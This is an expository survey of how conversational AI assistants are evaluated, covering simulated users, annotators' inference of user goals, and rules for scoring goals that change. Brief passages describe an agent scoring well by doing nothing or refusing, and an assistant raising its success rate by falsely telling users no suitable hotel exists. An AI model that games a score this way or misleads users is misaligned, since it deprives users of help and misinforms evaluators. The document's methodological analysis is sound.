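Measuring consistency doesn't expose the do-nothing agent, because it passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^8 on the airline tasks is also 38%. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting results alongside simple baselines, and a do-nothing agent is an obvious one. A benchmark could also require agents to tell the customer why they are refusing, but someone would then have to decide which explanations are acceptable.

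### Mistakes by the simulated user

The model playing the user can also cause a failure. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the user, to check whether it had departed from its instructions, misused its tools or replied unnaturally.

| Tasks | Conversations | Any user error | Error that prevented success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
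| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The errors in the last column include cases where the simulated user states an intention that contradicts its assigned goal. The agent may then do exactly what the user asks and still fail. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in the telephone tasks to the simulated phone, which limits what the user can do and supplies the facts the user reports.

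Such errors limit how high an agent can score. If the user's mistakes ruined a random 12% of runs, a perfect agent would have a pass^1 of 88% and a pass^4 of about 60% (0.88⁴). Some of the inconsistency that pass^k measures may therefore come from the simulated user. Newer models may simulate users better than GPT-4.1 did, but when agents score above 80%, the remaining failures are worth reading before blaming the agent. In *τ-Voice*, the spoken version of these tests, a qualitative analysis traced 79–90% of failures to the agent, leaving 10–21% with other causes.

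Simulated users also tend to tell the agent too much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same τ-bench tasks to people and to language models. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if available, an order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of the people's turns were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

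Revealing the hidden condition too early may be the most damaging flaw for unstated goals. The condition tests whether the agent will ask about it, but if the simulated user states it in the first message, the agent only has to follow an instruction.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people, who covered all 165 τ-bench tasks three times, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and had a higher success rate with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

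The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones, with GPT-4o using a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns, against 15.3% for people. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, one person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised for its uncertainty and told the agent to add three bags to the booking. An agent tested only with such customers is rarely exposed to people who are terse or annoyed.

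Asking the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and gave away less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, compared with 7% under the standard prompt and 6% for people. Overall it resembled people less than before, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from those with people.

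In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared people and simulated users on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They measured each task's difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, and chose three tasks at each of the six levels, from no successes to five. The simulated success rate therefore averaged 50%. The rate with participants from the United States was close to this, at 45.2%, but the differences were much larger within particular groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

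Part of the first gap probably comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may still pass it occasionally, so its results would probably improve somewhat on new runs, whoever plays the customer. Selection can't explain the second gap, because the rate with people fell well below the average for all the tasks.

The score also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. No single simulated user can represent everyone, either. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of those who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The two groups still differed in a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

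The results with people, though, do not give the agent's true success rate, because the participants were acting out assigned goals, as the MultiWOZ workers had, and Su and colleagues had found that such workers often stray from their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged that the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to screen out conversations in which people had played their part badly, but some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% may still come from people departing from the goal.

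Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also disagreed with the database check about what counted as success. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the answer keys are wrong, but a participant could also easily overlook an incorrect item number or refund method, so neither figure is an error rate for the check. Still, the disagreement is too large to treat a database match as equivalent to a user's own label.

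Simulated users are still useful for comparing many agents cheaply. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with them, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking of agents holds. An unchanged ranking doesn't establish the agents' actual success rates, because every score could be too high by a similar amount.

### Which unstated goals fit the method

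A simulated user can represent an unstated goal if researchers can write the goal down beforehand and software can recognise when an agent has met it. The 300-word limit qualifies because the instruction can tell the simulated user to mention the application form only if asked, and a program can count the words in the final letter. Mei Davis's preference for the larger saving also qualifies, even though it matters only once she learns that she can't have both. The agent can discover either requirement by asking.

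Agents don't always consult the person who holds the requirements. In *τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI developer builds a customer-service agent for a client who holds some of the requirements, and simulated customers then test the finished agent. Shi and colleagues report that the models "communicate almost nothing to the client". The outcome check can penalise this because the benchmark's designers know what the client would have said.

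Taste is harder to represent. One τ-bench customer asks to swap a lamp for a dimmer model, ideally with a mains adapter instead of battery or USB power. Those preferences correspond to product features, so exactly one lamp is correct. A person choosing a lamp might care how it looks on a desk, and might be equally happy with any of three. Similarly, if a user wants a cover letter to "sound like me", researchers could list some features of the user's style, but a letter might have them all and still feel wrong to the user. Barres and colleagues allow for checks written in ordinary language, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause of a fault. These can cover more than database checks can, but a person or model then has to judge whether the conversation meets the description.

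The method also can't represent a goal that the user forms during the conversation. Someone planning a holiday may have no view about trains until the assistant mentions a scenic route. Researchers can write a change of mind into the instructions, as AgentChangeBench does, but then they have chosen the new goal before the conversation starts. Yao and colleagues require a single correct database, so they can't leave the choice open. If the scenic route could persuade the simulated traveller, the correct booking would depend on what the assistant had suggested, and researchers would have no expected database to compare it with.

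## Working out afterwards what the user wanted

Most chatbot conversations have no written goal. An annotator scoring a public assistant's logs has only what the user typed and what the assistant replied, without an instruction sheet like the one for the tourist in MultiWOZ or an expected database like the one in τ-bench. The annotator has to write the goal before judging the outcome, and how they write it affects both the goal and the verdict.

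### A procedure for annotators

Researchers have tried most of the following steps, though usually in separate studies.

1. Decide what the annotator sees, and in what order.
2. Choose the form of the goal: a category, a sentence or a list of conditions.
3. Have the annotator write the goal before judging the outcome.
4. Have the annotator record which of the user's turns support each part of the goal.
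5. Allow several candidate goals, and allow "cannot tell".

The user's first request is a good first thing to show someone judging a later exchange. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, asked crowd workers whether the film recommendations in 40 conversations were relevant to the person asking. Agreement between workers had a kappa of 0.53 when they saw only the exchange in question and 0.70 when they also saw all the earlier turns. It was 0.75 when they saw the exchange and the message in which the person first said what they wanted, but only 0.51 when a GPT-4 description of the person's needs replaced that message. People in this dataset tended to keep to one preference, so the first message would be a poorer guide in conversations where the person's preferences change.

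The annotator should still see the rest of the conversation eventually. Siro and colleagues also asked workers how useful each reply was, and for this question they showed them the person's next message. Agreement was 0.68 when workers saw part of the history and 0.56 when they saw all of it, partly because the full history could contain contradictions that workers with less history couldn't see. For example, a person might say they would watch a film after saying earlier that they had already seen it.

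Goals are easiest to count when they are sorted into categories. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) sorts students' messages to ChatGPT by purpose, and its four annotators had an agreement score of 0.58 with 8 broad labels and 0.54 with 31 specific ones. But knowing the category is rarely enough to judge whether a conversation succeeded. "Editing a text" describes both the user who wanted a shorter cover letter and the one who needed it cut to 300 words, but a shorter letter that is still over 300 words satisfies only the first.

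A sentence can hold more detail. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators read a single prompt, with no reply, and described the user's underlying intent in one sentence. Two annotators seldom choose the same words, so researchers who want to compare them need a further judgement, or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, to decide whether their sentences describe the same goal. "Make the letter shorter" and "get the letter under the limit" could easily count as a match.

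A list of conditions avoids this, because a scorer can check each item separately, as the MultiWOZ script checks a hotel's area and price. People can also agree on such lists. Two annotators for *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) independently listed the intent and details in users' requests, with a kappa of 0.87. That figure measures agreement only on stated conditions, since they listed only what each request contained, and the benchmark is built on requests that were complete to begin with, which were 5.0% of the original pool. An annotator who also lists unstated conditions should mark them as inferred, so that a reader can tell how much of the goal came from the user.

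When annotators write down the user's goal before judging the outcome, they can tell whether they disagree about the goal or about the quality of the reply. If they record only verdicts, and one marks a success and the other a failure, either disagreement could be the cause. If a user only types "Hi", for example, one annotator may see a task where the other sees none, and written goals would reveal this before either gave a verdict. Writing the goal also shows when a verdict is impossible. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), annotators labelled chatbot responses as correct or incorrect, but used neither label when they couldn't judge correctness from the request, for instance because the student had given no instructions.

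Others can check an inferred goal more easily if the annotator marks the user messages that support it. In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (2025), three evaluators read each chat and decided whether they could infer the user's answer to a yes-or-no question. They chose between a clear inference, a tentative guess and too little information to guess. For the first two, they also marked the user's messages that contained the evidence. If annotators did the same for each condition of an inferred goal, readers could see which conditions had no supporting message and so came from the annotator, even if they may be reasonable.

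Offering a "cannot tell" option may not be enough. In *Identifying Re-finding Difficulty from User Query Logs*, Sadeghi, Blanco and colleagues (2014) asked assessors whether people seemed to be having difficulty finding a web page they had visited before. The assessors chose "not sure" for only 1.1% of judgements. Yet even experienced assessors with detailed guidelines disagreed about 21% of the time, so they must often have felt sure of opposite answers. Guidelines could specify when to use the option, for example whenever two plausible goals would lead to different verdicts.

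### Hindsight error

Suppose a user writes "Can you help me with my sister's wedding?" The assistant replies with a toast, and the user thanks it and leaves. An annotator who reads the whole exchange will probably write that the user wanted a toast, and record a success. But the first message could equally have come from someone who needed a gift, a seating plan or advice about a family quarrel.

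Hindsight error occurs when an annotator infers the user's goal from the assistant's answer and then finds that the answer meets it. This circular reasoning raises the measured success rate. The effect should be greatest for vague requests, since they leave the most unspecified, and the assistant is also most likely to have guessed wrong about what those users wanted.

The film study offers indirect evidence of this error. Workers who couldn't see the earlier turns judged more of the recommendations relevant than workers who could. Siro and colleagues attribute this to a positivity bias, in which workers who lacked the person's request assumed one that the recommendation would fit. But they didn't ask workers to write down the request they assumed, and a log annotator can normally read the real one. It is therefore still unknown how often annotators make the error when they can read the request.

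Hiding the assistant's replies at first can show when an annotator has inferred the user's goal from those replies. The annotator reads only the opening request and writes one or more candidate goals. The annotator then sees the replies and the user's later messages, and may revise the goals but has to keep the first version and cite a turn for each change. Suppose the annotator changes a goal to "a toast". The change is well founded if the user later wrote "I'm speaking after the best man", but suspect if the only support is that the assistant wrote a toast.

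Keeping both versions of the goals also gives a rough measure of the problem. If 85 of 100 conversations succeed by the revised goals but only 70 by the first ones, someone can reread the conversations whose verdicts changed and see which changes are based on the user's words. A stricter test would give two groups of annotators the same request with different replies, a toast for one group and a seating plan for the other. Since the user's goal would be the same for both groups, any systematic difference in the goals they wrote would come from the replies.

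Permanently hiding the assistant's replies would cause its own errors. A request like "Make the second one warmer" means little to someone who can't see the second one. A user may also have had no settled idea until the assistant suggested a toast, in which case the suggestion did shape the goal.

### Eleven searchers and four assessors

Even a careful annotator may write down the wrong goal, and the only way to learn how often this happens is to compare annotators' answers with what users say they wanted. The clearest such comparison is still Verberne and colleagues' study of web searches.

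*Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which 11 academic scientists and PhD students, all colleagues of the researchers, labelled their own Google queries. A browser plug-in recorded the queries. From time to time, the participants opened a form showing their queries from the past 48 hours and labelled what they had hoped to find, skipping any they wanted to keep private. They labelled 605 queries in all. Four of the researchers then filled in the same form as outside assessors, with at least two assessors for each query.

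The form covered seven aspects of a search. The topic came from a fixed list of 17. The action type was informational (finding something out), navigational (reaching a particular website) or transactional (doing something online, such as buying). The "modus" was the form of the desired result, such as text, an image or a map. The other four aspects, each rated from 1 to 4, were how much the result depended on a trustworthy source, on time and on place, and how specific it had to be.

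| Aspect of the search | Kappa between assessors | Kappa between assessor and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Modus | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Dependence on source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dependence on time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Dependence on place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Verberne and colleagues counted agreement of 0.4 or higher as at least moderate. The assessors reached that level with each other on four aspects (topic, place, time and modus), but with the searchers only on topic and place. They agreed more with each other than with the searchers on every aspect except dependence on source, where both figures are close to zero. Someone who saw only the agreement between assessors, in the middle column, would have accepted the labels for time and modus as moderately reliable, even though those labels were a poor guide to what the searchers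 wanted.

The assessors' agreement made their judgments look more valid than they were, because they worked from the same few words and filled the gaps in similar ways. Of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly dependent on time, only two contained a word about time. None of the 33 queries from people who wanted images contained a word such as "image" or "picture". One was "photosynthesis". Two assessors who see that word may agree only because they both assume the searcher wants to read about it.

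Assessors can agree perfectly with each other and still agree little with the searchers. In an invented example, two assessors label 100 queries, and both mark the same 10 as time-dependent because those queries name an event. Their kappa is 1. The searchers intended 30 of the queries to be time-dependent, including 6 of the assessors' 10. Each assessor therefore agrees with the searchers on 6 time-dependent queries and 66 others, or 72% of the total. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 66% agreement, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.18. Adding a third assessor who labels queries the same way would not change that figure.

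Better guidelines may make assessors agree more without making them more accurate. Among Sadeghi and colleagues' assessors, experience and detailed guidelines together raised agreement about whether searchers were having difficulty from 51.2% to 78.9%. Nobody asked the searchers themselves, so the assessors may have become better at recognising difficulty or may only have learned to apply the same rules.

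Some of the gap in the table probably has a different cause. The four assessors helped design the form, so they would have shared a sense of what a 3 for specificity meant. A searcher could know exactly what they wanted and still rate it differently. The low figures for action type are also hard to compare with those for topic, because searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as informational and kappa tends to be low when one category dominates. Comparing the two columns within a row is safer than comparing rows. The sample was also small and academic, so the exact values may not apply to other users, but the warning about relying on assessors' agreement does not depend on those values.

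### When the searchers' labels look wrong too

Verberne and colleagues treated the searcher's label as the correct one. A larger German study from the year before gives a reason for caution. In *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) had two crowd workers label each of 49,919 queries from the search portal T-Online. A query could be navigational, transactional, commercial or local, or any combination of these, and it counted as informational if none applied.

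The jurors often disagreed. At least one of them called 39% of the queries transactional, but both agreed on that label for only 11%. Lewandowski and colleagues then surveyed 549 searchers who had just entered one of the same queries, using a link on the portal's results page. The searchers' full set of labels matched the jurors' for only 11% of the queries. Searchers called 34.6% of their queries navigational, while both jurors called 68.3% of them navigational.

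So far this resembles the Dutch result, but Lewandowski and colleagues also doubted the searchers' answers. Some people had typed a web address such as "Facebook.com" and then said they had no particular website in mind. Others' descriptions of the perfect result suggested they were thinking about their searches in general. Leaving aside those descriptions, only 260 of the 549 responses passed the plausibility checks. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that neither the jurors nor the searchers had labelled intent satisfactorily, and that many in both groups had probably misunderstood the task.

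The two groups' labels are closer after the checks. Among the 260 plausible responses, searchers called 56.2% of the queries navigational and jurors 63.5%. This is partly because the checks removed searchers whose labels conflicted with the obvious reading of the query, which was almost all the jurors had to go on. An outsider applying the same checks to the Dutch data might have judged someone careless for typing "photosynthesis" and wanting a picture.

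The two studies are compatible if people can know what they want without knowing which of a researcher's categories it belongs to. The searcher knows what they were looking for and the juror doesn't. "Transactional" is a researcher's category, and the survey had to translate it into a long list of options that included banking, games and chat. The survey also asked people to describe the perfect result in their own words, which seems closer to what a scorer needs. A user who answers "a letter of at most 300 words" has given a condition that someone can check, without learning a classification scheme.

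Lewandowski and colleagues recommend using several outside jurors, asking why they disagree, and recording more than one intent with a weight for each. If four out of five jurors label a query "navigational", that intent gets a weight of 0.8, which is the share of jurors who read the query that way. It would also be the probability that the searcher meant it that way only if jurors' readings followed searchers' intentions, and the kappas above suggest that they often don't.

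### Whether a full conversation reveals more

Annotators of chat logs ought to do better than the search assessors, because a search query is often one or two words long, whereas a conversation may contain an explanation, several corrections and a reaction to each reply. But three recent studies suggest that much of what the user wanted stays hidden from outsiders. All three collected something from the user that outsiders' judgments could in principle be compared with.

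For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to chat with an assistant about tasks they chose themselves. As they chatted, participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply, producing 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations. One participant asked what looked like a routine question about preparing for a trip. Their notes showed that they were anxious and inexperienced at international travel, and that they found the assistant's checklist generic and thought it overlooked the conference they were going to. Their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown, which an annotator could easily take as a request about layout.

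The missing condition was still missing after several turns of that conversation. Across the whole collection, only 2.9% of user turns explicitly retried or revised an earlier request. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that users seldom need to retry. It may also mean that mildly disappointed users move on, as this traveller did, leaving no correction in the transcript for an annotator to learn from.

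Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, compared users' own answers with outsiders' guesses. While people were using a commercial chatbot, a pop-up asked them multiple-choice questions about their motives and feelings. Someone who asked how to make a blanket, for example, had to say whether it was to relax, as a gift, for personal use or out of curiosity. Outsiders later read the conversations and guessed the answers to 1,962 such questions from 327 users. With four options, random guesses would be right 25% of the time. Crowd workers were right 33% of the time. More carefully chosen and instructed annotators, who answered 300 of the questions, were right about 42% of the time.

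| Agreement among the three chosen annotators | Questions | Matched the user |
|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same answer | 46 | 63.0% |
| Two gave the same answer | 175 | 41.7% |
| All three differed | 79 | 25.3% |

The annotators did best when all three gave the same answer, but even then they were wrong in more than a third of cases. When all three differed, picking one of their answers at random did no better than blind guessing, which is a good argument for recording "cannot tell" instead of forcing a choice. Ma and colleagues add that this option means something different when a user chooses it. The user may have had no definite answer to give, whereas an unsure annotator lacks information.

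These percentages probably understate how well people can infer goals. Motives and feelings are harder to read than the result someone wants, and some of the options overlapped. A user looking for a heated pool had to choose among options such as "looking to relax", "need stress relief" and "seeking comfort". Outsiders also saw only the five most recent messages, with long replies cut short, and the crowd workers hurried. The lead authors work for the company behind the labelling system and offer it to other researchers, so they have a stake in the comparison's result. Still, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) also found limited agreement, with kappas of 0 to 0.45 between the emotions people reported in their own posts and those outside readers saw there.

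The third study examined purpose more directly. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) followed computer science students through a four-month programming project. Before each chat, students chose an intention from a list, such as generating code, debugging or asking about the programming language, or wrote their own. Two of the researchers later read 135 of the conversations and labelled each prompt with the intention that fitted it best. All the prompts matched the student's chosen intention in only 38.5% of conversations. In about a quarter, even the first prompt didn't match, before any reply from the assistant could have changed the student's mind.

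Wittig and colleagues put the opening prompt in a different category for 36.5% of the students who had chosen code generation, compared with 10.8% of those who had chosen debugging. They infer that students early in their careers struggle to decide in advance what they want. That may be so, but a student who knows the goal can also open with a different kind of prompt. Someone who wants working code may well start by asking how the language handles dates. In ISO's sense, that question is a task and the code is the goal. An annotator could label each prompt correctly and still get the goal of the conversation wrong, so the mismatches don't measure error by the students or the researchers.

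None of the three studies asked users to confirm or correct a full goal written by an annotator. That would be the most direct test of the procedure, but it would have to be done soon after the conversation, while the user still remembered what they wanted. Until someone does this with a good-sized sample, the search studies are the best guide to how outsiders' labels compare with users' own, though they probably make the task look somewhat harder than it is with a full conversation.

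### The procedure and the cover letter

An annotator who follows the five steps first sees only the pasted letter and the request to shorten it. Two conditions are easy to write down: the user stated that the letter should be shorter, and the annotator infers from the text that it should still work as an application for the same job. A length limit is a reasonable third guess, but no message supports it.

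The replies, revision requests and sign-off come next. The revision requests may add conditions, such as keeping a paragraph about a previous job, and each condition goes on the list with the turn it came from. "Thanks, that's fine" is evidence that the user accepted the letter, but not evidence about a word limit, because a user with one in mind might not have counted the words yet.

| Candidate goal | Support in the user's messages | Verdict |
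|---|---|---|
| A shorter letter for the same job | The request, the revisions and the sign-off | Met |
| A letter within a length limit | None, though the request is compatible with it | Cannot tell |
| An interview | The text is a job application | Cannot tell |

This record lists the stated goal as met without implying that the letter fitted the form. The second row also gives a question to ask if the user can still be reached: "Did the letter have a length limit, and if so, what was it?"

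## Scoring when the goal changes partway

Users often change their minds partway through a conversation, or ask for something else once they have an answer. The annotator's record for the cover letter lists three candidate goals, but it was written as if the user's goal stayed the same throughout. When the goal changes, the scorer has to decide which version counts, and that decision can change the score from a complete failure to a partial success.

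### Five kinds of change

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a central hotel under £100. What the user wants can then change in several ways.

| What the user does | Example | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | "By central I mean a short walk from the cathedral" | The goal is the same, but the assistant knows more about it |
| Revises it | "It doesn't have to be central" | A new version replaces the old one |
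| Adds another | "I also need train times" | The user now has two goals |
| Abandons one | "Never mind about the trains" | The goal ends without a result |
| Forms one from something the assistant said | The assistant mentions boat trips, and the user asks to book one | The conversation itself produced the goal |

Clarifying and revising are easy to confuse. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separate them formally. They describe what the user wants at turn t by a function fₜ, such as finding a restaurant, and a set of arguments Cₜ, such as the city and the type of food. Let Vₜ be the part of Cₜ that the user has told the assistant. Then:

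- the user clarifies if fₜ and Cₜ stay the same and only Vₜ grows
- the user revises if fₜ stays the same but an argument the user had already given takes a new value
- the user switches task if fₜ changes.

A scorer should apply a clarified condition to the whole conversation, but a revised one only from the point where the user changed it. In one example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York adds "I am vegan". The user was already vegan when they first asked, so a steakhouse was a bad answer from the start, even if the assistant couldn't have known. If the user instead changes New York to Brooklyn, a restaurant in Manhattan was still a good answer to the earlier request.

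Tack and colleagues know which kind of change occurred because they wrote the user's part, but an annotator often has to guess. *Joint Goal Segmentation and Goal Success Prediction on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks a voice assistant to play "Jackson" and gets a song by Johnny Cash and June Carter. The user then asks for Michael Jackson. This is probably a clarification, but someone who wanted the first song and then changed their mind could have said the same words.

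The reason for abandoning a goal can be just as unclear. Later in the same example, the user asks the assistant to turn on a lamp. The assistant finds several devices with that name and asks whether the user means the table lamp, and the user answers, "No, never mind." Wang and colleagues count this goal as a failure. That label is natural because the lamp stayed off, but the user might have decided they didn't need the light.

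Goals written in advance can allow for some of these changes. MultiWOZ goals include fallback conditions, such as a British restaurant if there is no Australasian one. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) notes that the tourists in MultiWOZ could also change their goal during the session if necessary. Without a written goal, the scorer has to work out both what the user wanted and when that changed.

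### Cutting a conversation into goal segments

A conversation with several goals needs several labels, so someone first has to divide it into goal segments, each made up of the turns that serve one goal. *Efficient Evaluation of Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Xu and Li, 2020) describes how labellers did this for a commercial voice assistant. The researchers choose a type of goal, such as shopping, and sample utterances that seem to express it. They then use a rule to gather the surrounding utterances into a session, up to a maximum number and a maximum time gap. Labellers transcribe the session, note the intention of each utterance, divide the session into goals, and mark each goal as fulfilled or not.

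Generous limits waste labour because they gather many irrelevant utterances. In the American data, only 58% of the utterances gathered this way belonged to a shopping goal. Lu and colleagues instead trained a model to choose the start and end of each session, which raised that share to 63.5%. But the model cut off part of the goal in 5.1% of cases, mostly when the goal was long. Giving long goals more weight in training reduced this to about 1%. Such cuts could distort a success rate, because a labeller who sees only part of a long goal may miss the turn where the user got the answer or gave up.

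Other researchers label each turn by whether it starts a new goal. Each "yes" begins a segment that runs until the next "yes". This works if users finish one goal before starting another, but they often don't. In *Beyond the Session Timeout*, Jones and Klinkner (2008) found that 16% of goals were interleaved with others in a hand-labelled sample of web searches from 312 user sessions. Chat users can also interleave goals, though they may do so more or less often than searchers did.

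For example, a user might find a hotel, ask about trains, and then ask whether the hotel has parking. If the annotator marks the parking question as a new goal, the hotel counts twice. If not, the question becomes part of the train goal. If the user needs parking and the hotel has none, the scorer will record the failure under either the train goal or a separate parking goal, and the hotel goal will still count as a success.

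Jones and Klinkner label each search query with the number of the goal it serves, so a later query can return to an earlier goal. The same method could work for conversations, although annotators would have to keep every earlier goal in mind. They would also need to give some turns two numbers. For example, a request for a hotel near the station where the user's train arrives serves both the train goal and the hotel goal.

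### One conversation, four success rates

Even after annotators agree on the segments, they need a rule for scoring goals that changed. Suppose the user in the hotel conversation asks for a central hotel under £100. The assistant replies that there are none, although its database lists one at £90. The user says the hotel doesn't have to be central, and the assistant books one on the ring road for £80. The user then asks for Sunday train times, gets Saturday's timetable twice, and gives up.

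| Rule | Goals it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | Central hotel under £100: failed | 0 of 1 |
| Latest version of each goal | Any hotel under £100: met. Train times: failed | 1 of 2 |
| Every version separately | Central hotel: failed. Any hotel: met. Train times: failed | 1 of 3 |
| Every turn must be right | Hotel: failed, because of the wrong reply. Train times: failed | 0 of 2 |

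A company that scores the original goal learns how many users got what they came for. This score counts the loss of the central hotel but leaves out the trains. It would also count a failure if the user had dropped "central" for their own reasons, such as a friend's offer to drive them.

Scoring against the latest version of the goal shows whether users left with what they wanted by the end of the conversation. This is closest to the usual meaning of success, and it is fair to an assistant whose user changed their mind. Scoring every version separately shows how often the assistant could satisfy a request as it stood at the time. But a user who tries five ideas adds five goals to the total, so indecisive users have a large influence on the success rate.

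A rule that requires every turn to be right measures how often users got a result without having to deal with a mistake. It can fail a conversation in which the user eventually got exactly what they first asked for. If the assistant had corrected itself and booked the £90 hotel, the booking would pass under the original-goal rule but still fail under this one.

A more serious weakness of the latest-version rule is that an assistant can score well by talking users out of goals it finds difficult. Suppose 100 users each want a central hotel under £100, and suitable rooms are available for all of them. Assistant A finds one for 80 users, and the other 20 leave without a booking. Assistant B finds one for only 50 and tells the other 50 that none exist, after which 40 accept a hotel elsewhere and 10 leave. By the latest version of each goal, B succeeds 90% of the time and A 80%. By the original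 goal, A still scores 80% but B scores 50%. Counting every version separately also puts A ahead, by 80% to 64%, because B met only 90 of 140 versions.

A company that chose between A and B by the latest-version rate would choose the one that misled half its users. Training an assistant to maximise that rate could also teach it to mislead users, since users who are falsely told "there are none" often switch to an easier request.

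Scoring against the original goal doesn't always work either, because sometimes there are no central hotels under £100 and the assistant is right to say so. Annotators could instead record whether each goal changed because the user reconsidered, the assistant gave correct information, or the assistant made a mistake. They would score against the latest goal in the first two cases and the earlier goal in the third. The hotel would then fail, because a false statement led the user to drop "central". But annotators would need access to the hotel database to apply this rule, since they can't tell from the transcript whether the assistant's statement was true.

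### Two rules at Amazon

Researchers at Amazon have published two systems that divide conversations into goals and score each one, but the systems treat mistakes along the way differently. Wang and colleagues built the earlier system, which was, as far as they knew, the first to do both tasks together. They trained RoBERTa-IQ, a language model that is small by current standards, on about 500,000 conversations with a voice assistant. For each turn, the model reads up to two turns on either side and the time between them, then predicts whether the turn begins a goal and whether the goal is a success, a failure or "unactionable". The prediction at the goal's last turn becomes the label for the whole goal.

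Scoring a conversation by its last turn allows it to succeed despite an earlier bad reply. The request for Jackson counts as a success because Michael Jackson was playing by the end. This method is close to the latest-version rule and, like that rule, can count a conversation as a success when the user has settled for less.

Annotators labelled 75% of the goals in the training data as successes, 11% as failures and 14% as unactionable, a category that Wang and colleagues don't define. Excluding the unactionable goals would raise the success rate from 75% to 87%, so readers need to know how they were counted in a published rate.

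To test the model, Wang and colleagues had three annotators label each of about 30,000 further conversations and took the majority label as correct. They then compared the model with a single annotator. On conversations of several turns, the model got a goal's boundaries right 4.4 percentage points less often than the annotator. But it got both the boundaries and the success label right 2.7 points more often.

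That second result is weaker than it looks, because the model was 0.9 points behind the annotator on a measure that combines precision and recall for each label. Wang and colleagues trace the gap to failures, which were rare in the training data. When most goals succeed, a model that tends to predict "success" can be more accurate overall but worse at finding failures.

In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the strict rule for AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions on topics such as leave, expenses and IT. Under this rule, the assistant "must get it right on the first attempt" and answer every follow-up correctly. If an employee gets the wrong policy, rephrases the question and then gets the right one, the goal counts as failed. They mention two alternatives, giving partial credit for each successful turn and judging only the final turn, but don't report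 results for either.

Three large language models produced the labels. Each model read the conversation, reasoned about it, and marked whether each turn started a new goal and whether the turn was a success or a failure. For failures, the models also chose one of seven causes, such as finding no relevant document. If at least two models agreed, their label was accepted. If all three disagreed, a human expert decided.

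This procedure sends fewer cases to experts than it might seem to. Three votes on a label with only two values always produce a majority, so the three models can't all disagree about whether a goal succeeded or where it began, though they can about the cause of a failure. If two models labeled a conversation a success and one labeled it a failure, it would count as a success without anyone checking it.

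By these labels, 1,488 of 1,915 goals (77.7%) succeeded. Among goals that took two or more turns, the rate was 66%. Piskala and colleagues conclude that complexity makes failure more likely, but the rule itself would produce some of this gap. If each reply independently has a 90% chance of being right, a one-turn goal succeeds 90% of the time, a two-turn goal 81% and a four-turn goal 66%. A wrong answer can also give the employee a reason to send another message, so some goals may have taken several turns because they failed.

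The segmentation also affects the rate. When the employee rephrases the policy question, the score is 0 of 1 if the model treats it as the same goal and 1 of 2 if the model treats it as a new one. Splitting goals too often would therefore make the strict rule more lenient.

Human experts reviewed some of the labels using the same written guidelines as the models. They agreed fully with the models in about 75% of cases. They disagreed about segmentation or turn quality in 13% of conversations, and about the cause of failure in 17%. Piskala and colleagues attribute the disagreements to ambiguous guidelines and expect to reduce disagreement below 5% by feeding corrections back into the models' instructions.

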